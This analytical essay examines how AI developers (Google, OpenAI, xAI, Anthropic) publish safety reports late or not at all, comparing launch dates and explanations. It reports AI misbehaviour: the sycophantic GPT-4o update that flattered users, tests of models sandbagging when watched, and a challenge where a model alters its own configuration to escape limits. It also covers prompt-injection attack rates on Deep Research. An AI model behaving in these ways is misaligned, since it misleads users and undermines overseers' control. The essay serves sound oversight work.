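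Performance on image questions barely changed, while the score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 39.5 points higher than that of the previous Deep Think, released ten weeks earlier. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, but a gain in reasoning could still be the "material increase in performance" that called for a new risk assessment under Google's framework.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, asked publicly whether he had missed the system card. The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project followed up, Google added that it had run "additional safety evaluations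 that confirm that the model was safe to launch".

On 19 February, a week after the update, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google called the model "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible", where "those breakthroughs" are the Deep Think results. Google's product page now labels the February mode *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*.

So the first answer rested on a factual error. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think. The February mode scored 53.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, with 46 of those points coming from the new model and 7.5 from Deep Think. Gallagher concludes that for seven days users appear to have had an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to the evaluation of its predecessor. She also calls 3.1 Pro "entirely new", which is a little overstated, since Google's card says it is based on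 Gemini 3 Pro. But Google said that 3.1 Pro had more than doubled its predecessor's reasoning performance, and the older model's results couldn't simply be applied to it.

Google may have wanted to keep 3.1 Pro secret until its launch, an ordinary commercial motive that might explain the spokesperson's answer. If so, Google also kept secret which model the safety tests covered.

### Did the tests come before the launch?

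It isn't publicly known whether Google had finished its safety tests by 12 February. In the 3.1 Pro card, Google reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", dated only to February 2026, so it did eventually test the combination that subscribers were using. The spokesperson's phrase "safe to launch" suggests that at least some tests came before the launch, but they gave no dates.

Google probably began testing before the 12 February launch, since the previous Deep Think mode spent at least 16 days in safety testing after Gemini 3 Pro came out, and this evaluation was published within a week. Either Google finished testing before launch and published the results a week late, or it sold access to the mode before it had the full results. The date of each test, had the card included it, would have shown which.

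According to thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's revised position was that the increase in capability didn't trigger the framework's requirements, but that it had done extra testing anyway and would share the results soon. This position has some merit, since skill at logic puzzles doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous, and Google's later results did not put the model at any capability threshold.

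Google had taken the opposite view of 2.5 Deep Think, which it evaluated in full. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was larger then, at 13.2 points over 2.5 Pro, compared with 7.4 points between the December and February modes. But the February update also ran on a new model, which is a better reason for new tests than any single score. Google's claim that performance had not materially increased is also hard to reconcile with its advertising an "unprecedented" result.

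Calvin complained that publishing becomes a disadvantage if companies that disclose risks face scrutiny and those that publish nothing do not. thezvi was glad that the tests existed but called both the delay and the claim that they weren't required "unacceptable". These criticisms hold even if the update was safe, because nobody outside Google and its testers had results to check that week.

### When the model only thinks for longer

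Before it emerged that Deep Think ran on a new model, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google on different grounds. thezvi quotes him as arguing that a model's abilities now depend on how much computation it uses to answer, and that anyone willing to build the right software around an existing model could already go well beyond Deep Think's abilities. Brown thought developers should measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computation per task. If they did that at the start, releasing a mode that thinks for longer wouldn't add much risk.

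thezvi replied that if outsiders could already match Google's method, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way in the first place, and if they couldn't, the method needed its own tests. He added that working out how to spend $1,000 usefully on one question is itself difficult, so a product that does it for you makes misuse easier.

Brown's argument explains well what developers should do about modes that only think for longer, but it doesn't excuse the February update, which came with new weights. Google's framework already partly follows Brown's approach. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind says it tries to equip models with suitable software and other aids during testing, so that the results also cover systems people are likely to build with them. The first Gemini 3 Deep Think shows how far such a mode can be from ordinary use. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reports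 that Deep Think cost 100 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro and scored 14 points higher on ARC-AGI-2.

OpenAI's o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, is a clearer case. OpenAI released it on 10 June 2025 without a separate system card. In the release notes, OpenAI said o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 card for safety details. In the API, o3-pro cost ten times as much as o3, at $20 per million input tokens, but the gains were modest. On a mathematics competition, for instance, OpenAI reported 93% for o3-pro and 90% for o3 at medium effort.

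OpenAI's reason holds up fairly well here. The company named the document it was relying on and explained why it applied, and nothing in the scores suggested a jump in capability. But OpenAI didn't say in the notice how much thinking time o3 had been given in the dangerous-capability tests. The old results would comfortably cover o3-pro if o3 had been allowed many attempts at each problem, but would be only a lower bound on o3-pro's capabilities if o3 had been tested only at ordinary settings. OpenAI could have told readers which it was with one sentence in the release notes.

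### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

The safety buffer and the argument about thinking time both concern a model's capabilities. An update can leave those capabilities almost unchanged and still make the model worse for its users, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

When OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, the model had been in ChatGPT for almost a year, and its system card had been public since August 2024. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

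OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem to a change in the rewards a model gets for good answers during fine-tuning. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

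The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the other results, a decision it later called wrong. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

For that reason, a new safety document probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake. OpenAI would have published good scores on the tests it had. But the case is strong evidence against assuming that a small update needs no explanation. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't actively announce it, and its release notes gave too little detail about what was different. Someone who noticed ChatGPT praising a terrible business plan that weekend had no document explaining how the model had changed, since the August 2024 card described an earlier version.

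A month earlier, OpenAI had published an addendum to the same card when it added image generation, an obvious new feature, to GPT-4o. It published no safety document for the later change in how the model responded to people. OpenAI said in its post-mortem that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launch. It promised afterwards to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to explain known limitations when it announces incremental updates.

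### One full report per model family

Google handles constant updates by writing one long report and attaching shorter cards to it. In its May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report "once per model family's release". It took a similar approach to framework reports with Gemini 3. The long report from November 2025 covers Gemini 3 Pro, and later models in the family have shorter cards, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025).

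Much of a long report doesn't need rewriting for each model. For example, the Gemini 3 Pro report explains how Google studied more than ten major cyberattacks and asked experts to estimate the cost of each stage, to judge how much AI might reduce those costs. That work is equally useful for the next model, and repeating it in every card would only make the new results harder to find.

The arrangement works less well for results. The 3.1 Pro card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card under ten headings, including known limitations, safety policies, and risks and mitigations. For more detail on the dangerous-capability tests, it points to the Gemini 3 Pro framework report. Google published that report three months before it released 3.1 Pro, so the report can explain the methods but can't contain the new model's scores. thezvi called the summary in the new card "way better than nothing" but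 a very poor precedent for a model that was a real candidate for the frontier.

In July 2026, the only full safety report on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page was still the one for Gemini 3 Pro, so the family's full report described a weaker model than the one Google had been selling since February. This is a predictable weakness of the policy, because the report comes early and developers keep improving the family afterward.

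The same question arises on a larger scale with Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) runs to more than 90 pages, with separate chapters on misuse and loss of control. It covers outside testing, resistance to jailbreaks, and whether the model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Google published far less for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

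For Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu called "our next frontier model" later that month, Google can reasonably reuse Argon's account of how attackers might misuse a model, but it can't rely on Argon's cyber results because it presents Carbon as stronger in that area. The family argument could be better for the cheaper Gemini 4 Neon, if Google shows that Neon is weaker in each dangerous area than a sibling it has tested.

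The relevant facts are whether two models share their training and how far apart they score. A shared name doesn't establish either, because companies choose family names partly for marketing. Two models called Gemini 4 may have more or less in common than Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

### Addenda and point releases

An addendum gives readers the new results without repeating the old document. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.1 on launch day, 12 November 2025, three months after the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI reported new safety scores for both versions of the model, Instant and Thinking, and still treated Thinking as High capability in biology and chemistry, with the matching safeguards. It also added tests that weren't part of its earlier baseline, on how the model responds to signs of delusion or mania and whether it encourages emotional dependence. Those tests were sensible after the GPT-4o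 episode, since the update was partly meant to make ChatGPT warmer.

Anthropic did much the same for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Its policy at the time required comprehensive tests when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo them, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 was not. Although it could have relied on the existing Claude 4 system card, it voluntarily ran a smaller set of tests and published an addendum explaining why the full set wasn't required. Customers could see how Anthropic had applied its policy and look at the evidence.

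Anthropic writes a new system card for bigger point releases. It released Claude Opus 4.6 and its card on 5 February 2026, a week before the Deep Think update. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed on 17 February, also with its own card. Both names suggest small steps from the previous versions, but Anthropic didn't rely on the older documents.

Anthropic uses some models as proxies for others in its Risk Reports. In the August 2026 report, the long chapter on misaligned models focuses on Mythos 5 and a model Anthropic calls Model 2, and Anthropic covers its other models in about a page. That is reasonable for sabotage if those two are the most capable. But each model's own system card should still report how readily it flatters users and how easily it can be jailbroken.

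Readers of an addendum must put several documents together to understand one model. A developer can make this easier by listing which earlier results still apply and which the new ones replace. An addendum can be short. The whole section on dangerous capabilities in the 3.1 Pro card fills about three of its nine pages. If Google had attached those three pages to its announcement on 12 February, Deep Think subscribers would have known which model they were using and how it had done in the tests.

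## Reports promised for later, and launches with no explanation

When Google defended the February 2026 Deep Think update, it also said it would share its extra test results soon. A delay of a few days is hard to object to, because a careful document takes time to write. But companies can promise a later report in two very different situations, and they seldom say which applies.

### Unfinished tests and unpublished results

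The company may not have finished its tests. If so, it chose to launch without some results, and early users are relying on a judgement that those results could overturn. How serious this is depends on which tests are missing. OpenAI's framework since April 2025, version 3.1 of Google's framework and the June 2026 version of xAI's all require some evaluation of dangerous capabilities before a covered launch. A company bound by one of these rules can't say that the required tests are still running without admitting that it broke the rule. It can say that other work is unfinished, such as a long study of how people use the model.

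Or the company may have finished the tests but not yet written them up. The launch decision may then have been sound, but customers have to wait for results the company already has while the report is edited and approved. The company could publish the main scores on launch day and the full document later.

A vague promise to publish later can reassure people that the company is taking care of the safety tests, while excusing the delay by implying that something isn't ready. Google called the Gemini 2.5 Pro card "forthcoming", which was compatible both with Doshi's statement that the safety tests were complete and with Bankston's suspicion that they weren't.

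### Deep Research

On 2 February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web and then writes a report. It ran on an early version of o3, more than two months before o3 itself came out. At first only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use it, with a limit of 100 queries a month. Pro subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area got access on 5 February.

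OpenAI published no safety results on the day it launched Deep Research. Its launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), reported a score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, about twice o3-mini's 13.0%, though Deep Research could browse the web. The company planned "even more rigorous testing" over the following weeks and months. It expected to give the feature to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan in about a month if the safety checks kept meeting its standards.

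The commentary *We're in Deep Research* judged the feature probably safe but asked how anyone outside OpenAI would know. It also noted that OpenAI had released the system card for o3-mini, a weaker system, only two days earlier.

On 3 February OpenAI added a notice to the launch post. It said it had already run safety tests, dangerous-capability evaluations and governance reviews on the underlying model, and had rated it a medium risk. It had also tested the risks that come from browsing the web. OpenAI promised the system card "when we widen access to Plus users" and published it on 25 February, 23 days after the launch. Willison (2025) noted in *Deep research System Card* that Plus users began getting access the same day, with 10 queries a month.

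OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) confirms that the company ran its dangerous-capability evaluations, including "a final sweep", before launching to Pro users. OpenAI then did more human probing and automated testing of selected risks before widening access. So it had the main ratings on 2 February, while some other results were still pending.

The unfinished work is a fair reason for publishing a second, fuller document later, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI told Pro users only "Medium" about the finished part. OpenAI rated models in four categories at the time, and it rated Deep Research medium in all of them, including cybersecurity, where no earlier OpenAI model had been rated that high. Readers of the February notice couldn't have known this, because a model that is medium in one category and low in the rest also gets an overall rating of medium.

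The restricted access partly excuses the delay. A cap of 100 queries a month and a price of $200 kept the audience small, and OpenAI was monitoring it. But anyone willing to pay could join, so this was a public launch. OpenAI's explanation is still the best among the late cases, because OpenAI said the main tests were done, gave their overall result, and tied the card's release to an event everyone would see.

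### GPT-4o and the risk scorecard

OpenAI had told users more on the day it launched GPT-4o nine months earlier, on 13 May 2024, although the full system card took much longer. People on the free plan also got access at launch. The launch page, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), has a scorecard dated 8 May with ratings in all four risk categories, before and after safety measures. GPT-4o was medium for persuasion and low for everything else. OpenAI promised further details on the model's "full range" of inputs and outputs in a "forthcoming system card", but gave no date.

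OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) came out on 8 August, 87 days after the model launched. It describes four phases of outside red teaming, from early March to late June, and concentrates on spoken conversation. This explains much of the wait, because OpenAI had launched the model with text and images only and was holding back the new voice mode. That mode was still in a limited trial when the card appeared, so the card wasn't late in covering its risks.

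The explanation is weaker for text and images, which free users had from the first day. OpenAI wrote in a footnote to the card that it had found no risks there beyond those in its GPT-4 cards. That finding is one sentence long and would have fit on the launch page.

OpenAI also published the card while outside testers were still working on the API version, and said so in the text. It evidently didn't think a safety document has to wait until all testing is over. In *GPT-4o System Card*, Stein-Perlman (2024) welcomed the publication and noted that METR and Apollo did their evaluations after deployment. A launch-day card would have had to leave those out, but it could have included OpenAI's own evaluations.

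If the scorecard counts as a safety document, GPT-4o launched with one. It gave ratings but no test scores or description of the methods. Even so, a small table like it on the Deep Research page would have let Pro users see the cybersecurity rating three weeks sooner.

### What could justify a short delay

Waiting for outside testers is the most common legitimate reason for a late safety document. Testers have other clients, they usually need a nearly final model, and some insist on writing up their own findings, so their chapter may not be ready at launch. But that only justifies leaving out their chapter, since the developer can still publish the rest. The developer also has some control over the schedule because it decides when to invite the testers.

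Checking for hazardous detail is in principle a better reason for delay, because dangerous information can't be withdrawn once it is published. A report on biological tests might describe exactly which step of a procedure the model helped with, and a specialist should read that passage before it is published. But the developer knows months ahead that it will need this review, and the review usually concerns only a few pages, so the developer can publish the rest in the meantime.

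A developer might also want time to check its figures, and xAI's two summer 2026 models give some evidence on whether waiting helps. xAI published the Grok 4.5 card six days after launch and still had to revise it six days later. The Grok 4.6 card is dated the day of the launch, and five days later xAI corrected its results on four tests, including those for hacking and self-harm. Early readers of the Grok 4.6 card had mostly correct information from the start, and the revised version begins with a list of the changes. Publishing promptly and correcting openly served them better than a week without a card would have.

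An emergency can justify a late report. If a developer finds that its current model is encouraging people to harm themselves, it should replace the model first and write the report afterwards. But few launches are emergencies, and even in an emergency the developer can publish a paragraph on launch day describing it.

A developer with any of these reasons can still publish something at launch. Suppose Northlake, the hypothetical company from earlier, launches a new model on 1 June after finishing six of eight planned sets of tests. An outside firm will complete a hacking exercise on 15 June, and a study of long conversations ends on 20 June. Northlake can publish six results on launch day, name the two that are missing and say when they are due. A bank worried about hacking can then wait two weeks, while a school that only needs to know how the model handles disallowed content can go ahead.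 If Northlake instead publishes nothing until 25 June, outsiders can't tell before then whether it has run any of the tests.

### Grok 4

Unlike the developers in these cases, xAI gave no explanation when it launched Grok 4 without a safety document on 9 July 2025, and it did not say whether one would follow. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes an hour-long demonstration in which Elon Musk, the company's founder, called the model better than PhD level in everything. Nobody mentioned during the demonstration that an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler" the day before.

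Researchers at competing companies objected publicly the following week. TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI* reports that Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He said that without a system card, it was unclear what safety training the model had received. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reports that he named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as developers that usually publish such documents.

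Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless". He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own release practices, but wrote that they at least did something to assess safety before deployment and document their findings, and that "xAI does not".

Marks made claims about both testing and documentation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, disputed the one about testing. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that Hendrycks denied that the company had done no safety testing and said it had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results. xAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed or would be released, and it didn't respond to TechCrunch.

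Barak and Marks both worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but anyone could verify that there was no card. Hendrycks was in a position to know about the tests, so his statement is some evidence that they took place. If he was right, xAI had finished at least some tests but had neither published the results nor promised to publish them later. He also did not answer Marks's questions about which evaluations xAI ran, whether it ran them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

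xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after launch. "Last updated" appears beside the date, so a version could have existed slightly earlier, but ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, describes it as the company's first model card, published together with the new framework. xAI gives no reason in the card for the timing. It might have been waiting for its framework, or answering its critics, or following a plan it had all along, and there is no public evidence for choosing between these.

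The delay also affected which version of Grok 4 the card covered. Soon after launch, xAI found that the model was searching the web for its own surname and picking up the "MechaHitler" joke, and was looking up Musk's opinions when people asked for its own. The company changed the model's written instructions to stop this. In August, xAI reported results for the versions "now available to our customers", with safeguards that included those instructions. People who used Grok 4 in its first days therefore never got test results for the system they had used. The same can happen with any late card if the developer keeps repairing the product in the meantime.

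### Grok 4.20, 4.5 and 4.6

xAI became more regular after that. By November 2025 it had published a card for Grok 4 Fast as well as xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November. But when it opened Grok 4.20 to the public as a beta in February 2026, the card was again weeks behind. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has the date 7 April, so the lag was between 38 and 65 days, depending on the day in February from which one counts.

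In that card, xAI says that it ran evaluations "throughout" training and that outside testers had an early snapshot of the model, so some results probably existed by February. The published results are mostly for the final deployed version, and xAI doesn't say whether beta users had that version or an earlier one. xAI gives no reason in the card for waiting. It doesn't cite the beta label, and the word "beta" never appears.

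Press reports on Grok 4.5 conflict with the company's own files. Its developer, xAI, had become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX and taken the name SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July 2026 that the model was available that day through the company's developer console, its coding tool Grok Build, and every plan of the coding service Cursor. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) puts the public launch on 9 July, a day after Cursor users got access. Cursor's customers are members of the public, so the lag should be measured from 8 July.

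Park wrote that the company had released Grok 4.5 with no model card, no system card "and no safety benchmarks of any kind". The company hosts two versions of a model card. The first, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), is dated 14 July and includes results on hacking, biology, jailbreaks and refusals. The second is a revision dated 20 July. If the printed dates are right, Park's statement was correct at launch but out of date six days later.

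xAI gave no reason for those six days. If it followed its June 2026 framework, some results existed on 8 July and only their publication was outstanding.

The revision changed some of the reported results. On CyberGym, a test of attacking known software flaws, the first version shows Grok 4.5 on top with 80.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with 0%, because Opus had refused the tasks. The revised chart gives Opus 78.1% and adds two models that score higher than Grok. The revision also seems to have introduced a mistake. Grok's score on a search test falls from 85.3% to 38.4%, and both figures now given for that test match those for an unrelated database test. The revised card doesn't open with a list of changes, so readers would have to compare the two files to notice any of this.

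SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The cover of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives that same date, along with a revision date of 17 August. The revision's list of changes mentions corrected results, so there must have been an earlier version. The card therefore came out on launch day if the printed date is accurate, and less than five days later if the company backdated it. After the launch, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) claimed that the company had shipped a model without a card "for the second consecutive release", although the Grok 4.5 card was about a month old by then.

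Forkast may have missed the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards because xAI keeps them on a different web server from its earlier ones. A link in the announcement solves that problem. But Forkast's claim was wrong, and repeating it makes xAI's record look worse than it is. The company went from publishing no cards before August 2025 to publishing them with a six-day lag, and then with no lag, although it never explained any of the gaps.

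### The lags compared

The table lists the launches with late or missing documents, and several where the document came out the same day. "None" in the last column means the developer gave no public reason at the time.

| Release | Launch | First safety document | Lag in days | Explanation for the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 (risk ratings at launch) | Card "forthcoming" |
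| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | Card to come with Plus access |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 February 2025 | No card | – | Experimental model only |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Same day | 0 | No gap |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Card "forthcoming"; experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 May 2025 (scores, no card) | 30 | Not a frontier model |
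| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | None for the update | – | None |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | None of its own | – | Covered by the o3 card |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 | None |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | Same day | 0 | No gap |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day | 0 | No gap |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Same day | 0 | No gap |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 7 | Existing evaluations applied |
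| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | Same day | 0 | No gap |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Same day | 0 | No gap |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 38 to 65 | None |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 | None |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Same day | 0 | No gap |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Same day | 0 | No gap |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon have no rows because it is unclear whether, or when, Google published cards for them.

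The table includes the late releases because people argued about them, so it can't show how often developers are late, and two punctual launches don't prove that Anthropic is always on time. The lags also depend on which document you count. TechCrunch wrote in July 2025 that Google had waited "months" to publish a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is true of the technical report, which took 84 days, but not of the first model card.

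The table shows that the companies with late documents could also publish on time. In the same week, OpenAI released the Deep Research card 23 days late and the GPT-4.5 card on launch day. In July 2026 it published a card covering three models on the day GPT-5.6 became widely available, one day after Grok 4.5 came out without a card. Staff shortages may still explain a particular delay, but a company making that argument would have to say what was different about that launch.

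The same delay also matters more than it used to, because models are replaced sooner. Grok 4.5 was xAI's newest flagship for 35 days before Grok 4.6 replaced it, and its card was missing for six of those days, about a sixth of the time. If the card had taken 42 days, as Grok 4's did, it would have appeared a week after Grok 4.6.

### Making the promise checkable

OpenAI and Google eventually kept the promises described here. The table measures the wait from the day of the promise, not from the launch.

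| Promised document | Date or event attached | Wait after the promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o card | None | 87 days |
| Deep Research card | Access for Plus users | 22 days, on the day of the event |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card | None | 14 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro dangerous-capability results | None ("soon") | 12 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro technical report | General availability | 62 days, on the day of the event |
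| Deep Think upgrade results | None ("soon") | A week at most |

To their credit, when either company says a report is coming, it probably is. But reports described as "soon" or "forthcoming" took anywhere from a few days to almost three months, so a customer deciding whether to wait for one couldn't have relied on those words to plan.

A promise with a deadline is useful even when the company misses it, because outsiders can tell when it is late. In the draft framework it published in February 2025, xAI planned to release an updated version within three months. The update took more than six months, and outsiders could see in May that xAI had missed its deadline. OpenAI described GPT-4o's card only as "forthcoming", so nobody could say when it became overdue.

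Both promises tied to an event were kept on the day of the event. An event is easy to observe, and a company that won't widen access until the card is out has a commercial reason to finish it. But the company controls the event. If OpenAI had found a problem and kept Deep Research on the Pro plan for a year, the card would not have been due in that time, even though Pro users would have had more reason to want it. The event may also never happen, as with Gemini 2.0 Pro, so such a promise also needs a final deadline.

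A company could meet the promised date with two pages of generalities, so its promise should also specify which tests the document will cover, which of them were complete when the company decided to launch, and which version of the model was tested. If the promise doesn't specify the version, the company could fix the model between launch and publication and report results only for the fixed version.

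OpenAI could have met all these conditions by adding a few lines to its notice of 3 February 2025. It could have promised to publish the card when Plus users got access or on 2 March, whichever came first, and to report any changes made to the model before then. It could also have listed the four risk ratings and stated that the evaluations behind them were complete before launch, while further tests of selected risks were still under way. Pro subscribers who read the notice would have known about the new cybersecurity rating immediately, and on 3 March anyone could have checked whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

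## What late documents and outside tests revealed

A company that launches a model first and reports on it later assumes that early users lose nothing important in the meantime. That assumption can now be checked for several models. Developers published safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Research, Grok 4, Grok 4.20 and the February 2026 Deep Think upgrade after launch, and outside researchers tested GPT-4.1, which never got a system card.

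Some findings are about dangerous capabilities and others about misbehaviour, and they matter to different readers. A bank that runs a chatbot can't do much about the model's knowledge of virology, but it can add filters if it knows the model is easy to manipulate. Governments and security teams care more about the virology.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and hacking

The first Gemini 2.5 Pro card came 22 days after launch and would hardly have changed anyone's mind. Google gave scores relative to an older model and listed the main safety limitations as refusing too much and sounding "preachy". In *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Gülen (2025) quoted two disappointed policy researchers, Peter Wildeford and Thomas Woodside. Wildeford thought outsiders couldn't use the card to verify Google's commitments. Woodside pointed out that Google had last published dangerous-capability results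 in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. The article is wrong that the card left out Google's safety framework altogether, since only the results were missing.

The important finding in Google's June technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici et al., 2025), was that the model had passed the alert threshold for helping cyberattackers. The capability threshold, which is higher, is the level at which a model cuts the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. Google's main test was a set of 48 challenges that required the model to extract a hidden piece of information from a simulated system. The model solved 7 of the 8 easy challenges, 14 of the 28 medium ones and 6 of the 12 hard ones, which Google set at the level of an experienced professional. The scoring was generous, because one success in 30 to 50 attempts counted as a solution. On an older set of exercises, the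 model solved only 1 of 13 hard ones.

Google thought a revised model might reach the capability threshold within "the next few months", so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. That warning would have been useful to people who defend networks, though less so with each week of delay. They couldn't have had it before 28 April, when Google first published results from these tests. But Google's summary covers every version up to June, so it isn't clear that the March model had already passed the alert threshold.

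The other results were mostly reassuring. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no capability threshold, and it failed 8 of the 11 situational awareness challenges in all 50 trials. These challenges test whether a model can work out how its developers set it up and use that knowledge. Outside testers found Gemini's chemical and biological advice too general to help an attacker. They tested a version from 6 May, so a launch-day model card could have included their findings only if Google had invited them earlier.

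### The biology warning in the Deep Research card

Subscribers who paid for Deep Research in its first three weeks knew only that its overall risk was rated Medium. In the system card, published later, OpenAI warned that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It expected them to cross that line soon, which would mean a High rating. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a model only if the risk was Medium or lower with safeguards in place.

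The evidence for the warning was mixed. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, a research version without the final safety training scored 62% when it could browse the web. Every model OpenAI compared beat the average human score on that test. On open-ended questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, the released model scored 28% with browsing, while the median expert scored 42%. The released model reliably refused to answer OpenAI's long questions about making a biological threat, which made it safer than its knowledge alone would suggest.

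Most subscribers had no use for this warning on 2 February, but governments and biosecurity specialists did, because OpenAI was also urging others to prepare, for instance by tightening the physical security of dangerous materials. OpenAI could have included the warning in its 3 February notice if its staff had already reached that conclusion.

The cybersecurity rating, up from Low in OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, was also new information. Deep Research solved 47% of professional-level hacking exercises without browsing and 70% with it, when given 12 attempts at each. But OpenAI found that the model had often used browsing to look up published solutions. After OpenAI removed those attempts, the success rate on a single try with browsing fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, about the same as without browsing. Publishing the 70% figure without this analysis would have given a false impression, so some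 time for analysis was worthwhile here.

The findings on misbehaviour were good news. Deep Research reads many unfamiliar web pages, any of which could contain a prompt injection. Before OpenAI added protections, text attacks succeeded between 1.5% and 4% of the time, depending on the type. Afterwards, no type succeeded more than about 0.5% of the time. The highest success rate for image attacks fell from 18.5% to 2.6%, though OpenAI ran fewer than 40 attacks of each type. A cautious company might have started using Deep Research sooner if it had seen these results, so a late document can also delay customers it would have reassured.

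### What the Deep Think tests found

The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card came out a week after subscribers got the Deep Think upgrade. Two of its results stand out, both on dangerous capabilities.

Google used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to measure how well the model could do the work of AI researchers. The score for each task compares the model's solution with one written by a human expert:

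score = (model's result − starting result) ÷ (expert's result − starting result)

Google DeepMind reported average scores of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think, on a scale where the starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. In one task, the newer model cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the expert's version took 94.

Beating an expert's solution is less alarming than it sounds because the tasks are short and self-contained, unlike real research. For that reason, Google had set its alert threshold above human performance when it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it hasn't published the threshold as a number. In November 2025, Google DeepMind called Gemini 3 Pro's result "substantially below" the threshold, and in February it called the new result only "beneath" it. The omission of "substantially" may not mean anything, but readers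 have no other way to judge how close the new result is to the threshold.

The other result was for situational awareness, where Deep Think succeeded almost 100% of the time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. In one, a setting limits the model to very short outputs but the task needs a long one, so the model has to notice the limit and change its own configuration. A model that can do this might also be able to loosen restrictions its operators want to keep. Deep Think was inconsistent on the other challenges and no better than Gemini 3 Pro at stealth, which means pursuing a forbidden goal without getting caught. Google therefore judged it below the alert threshold.

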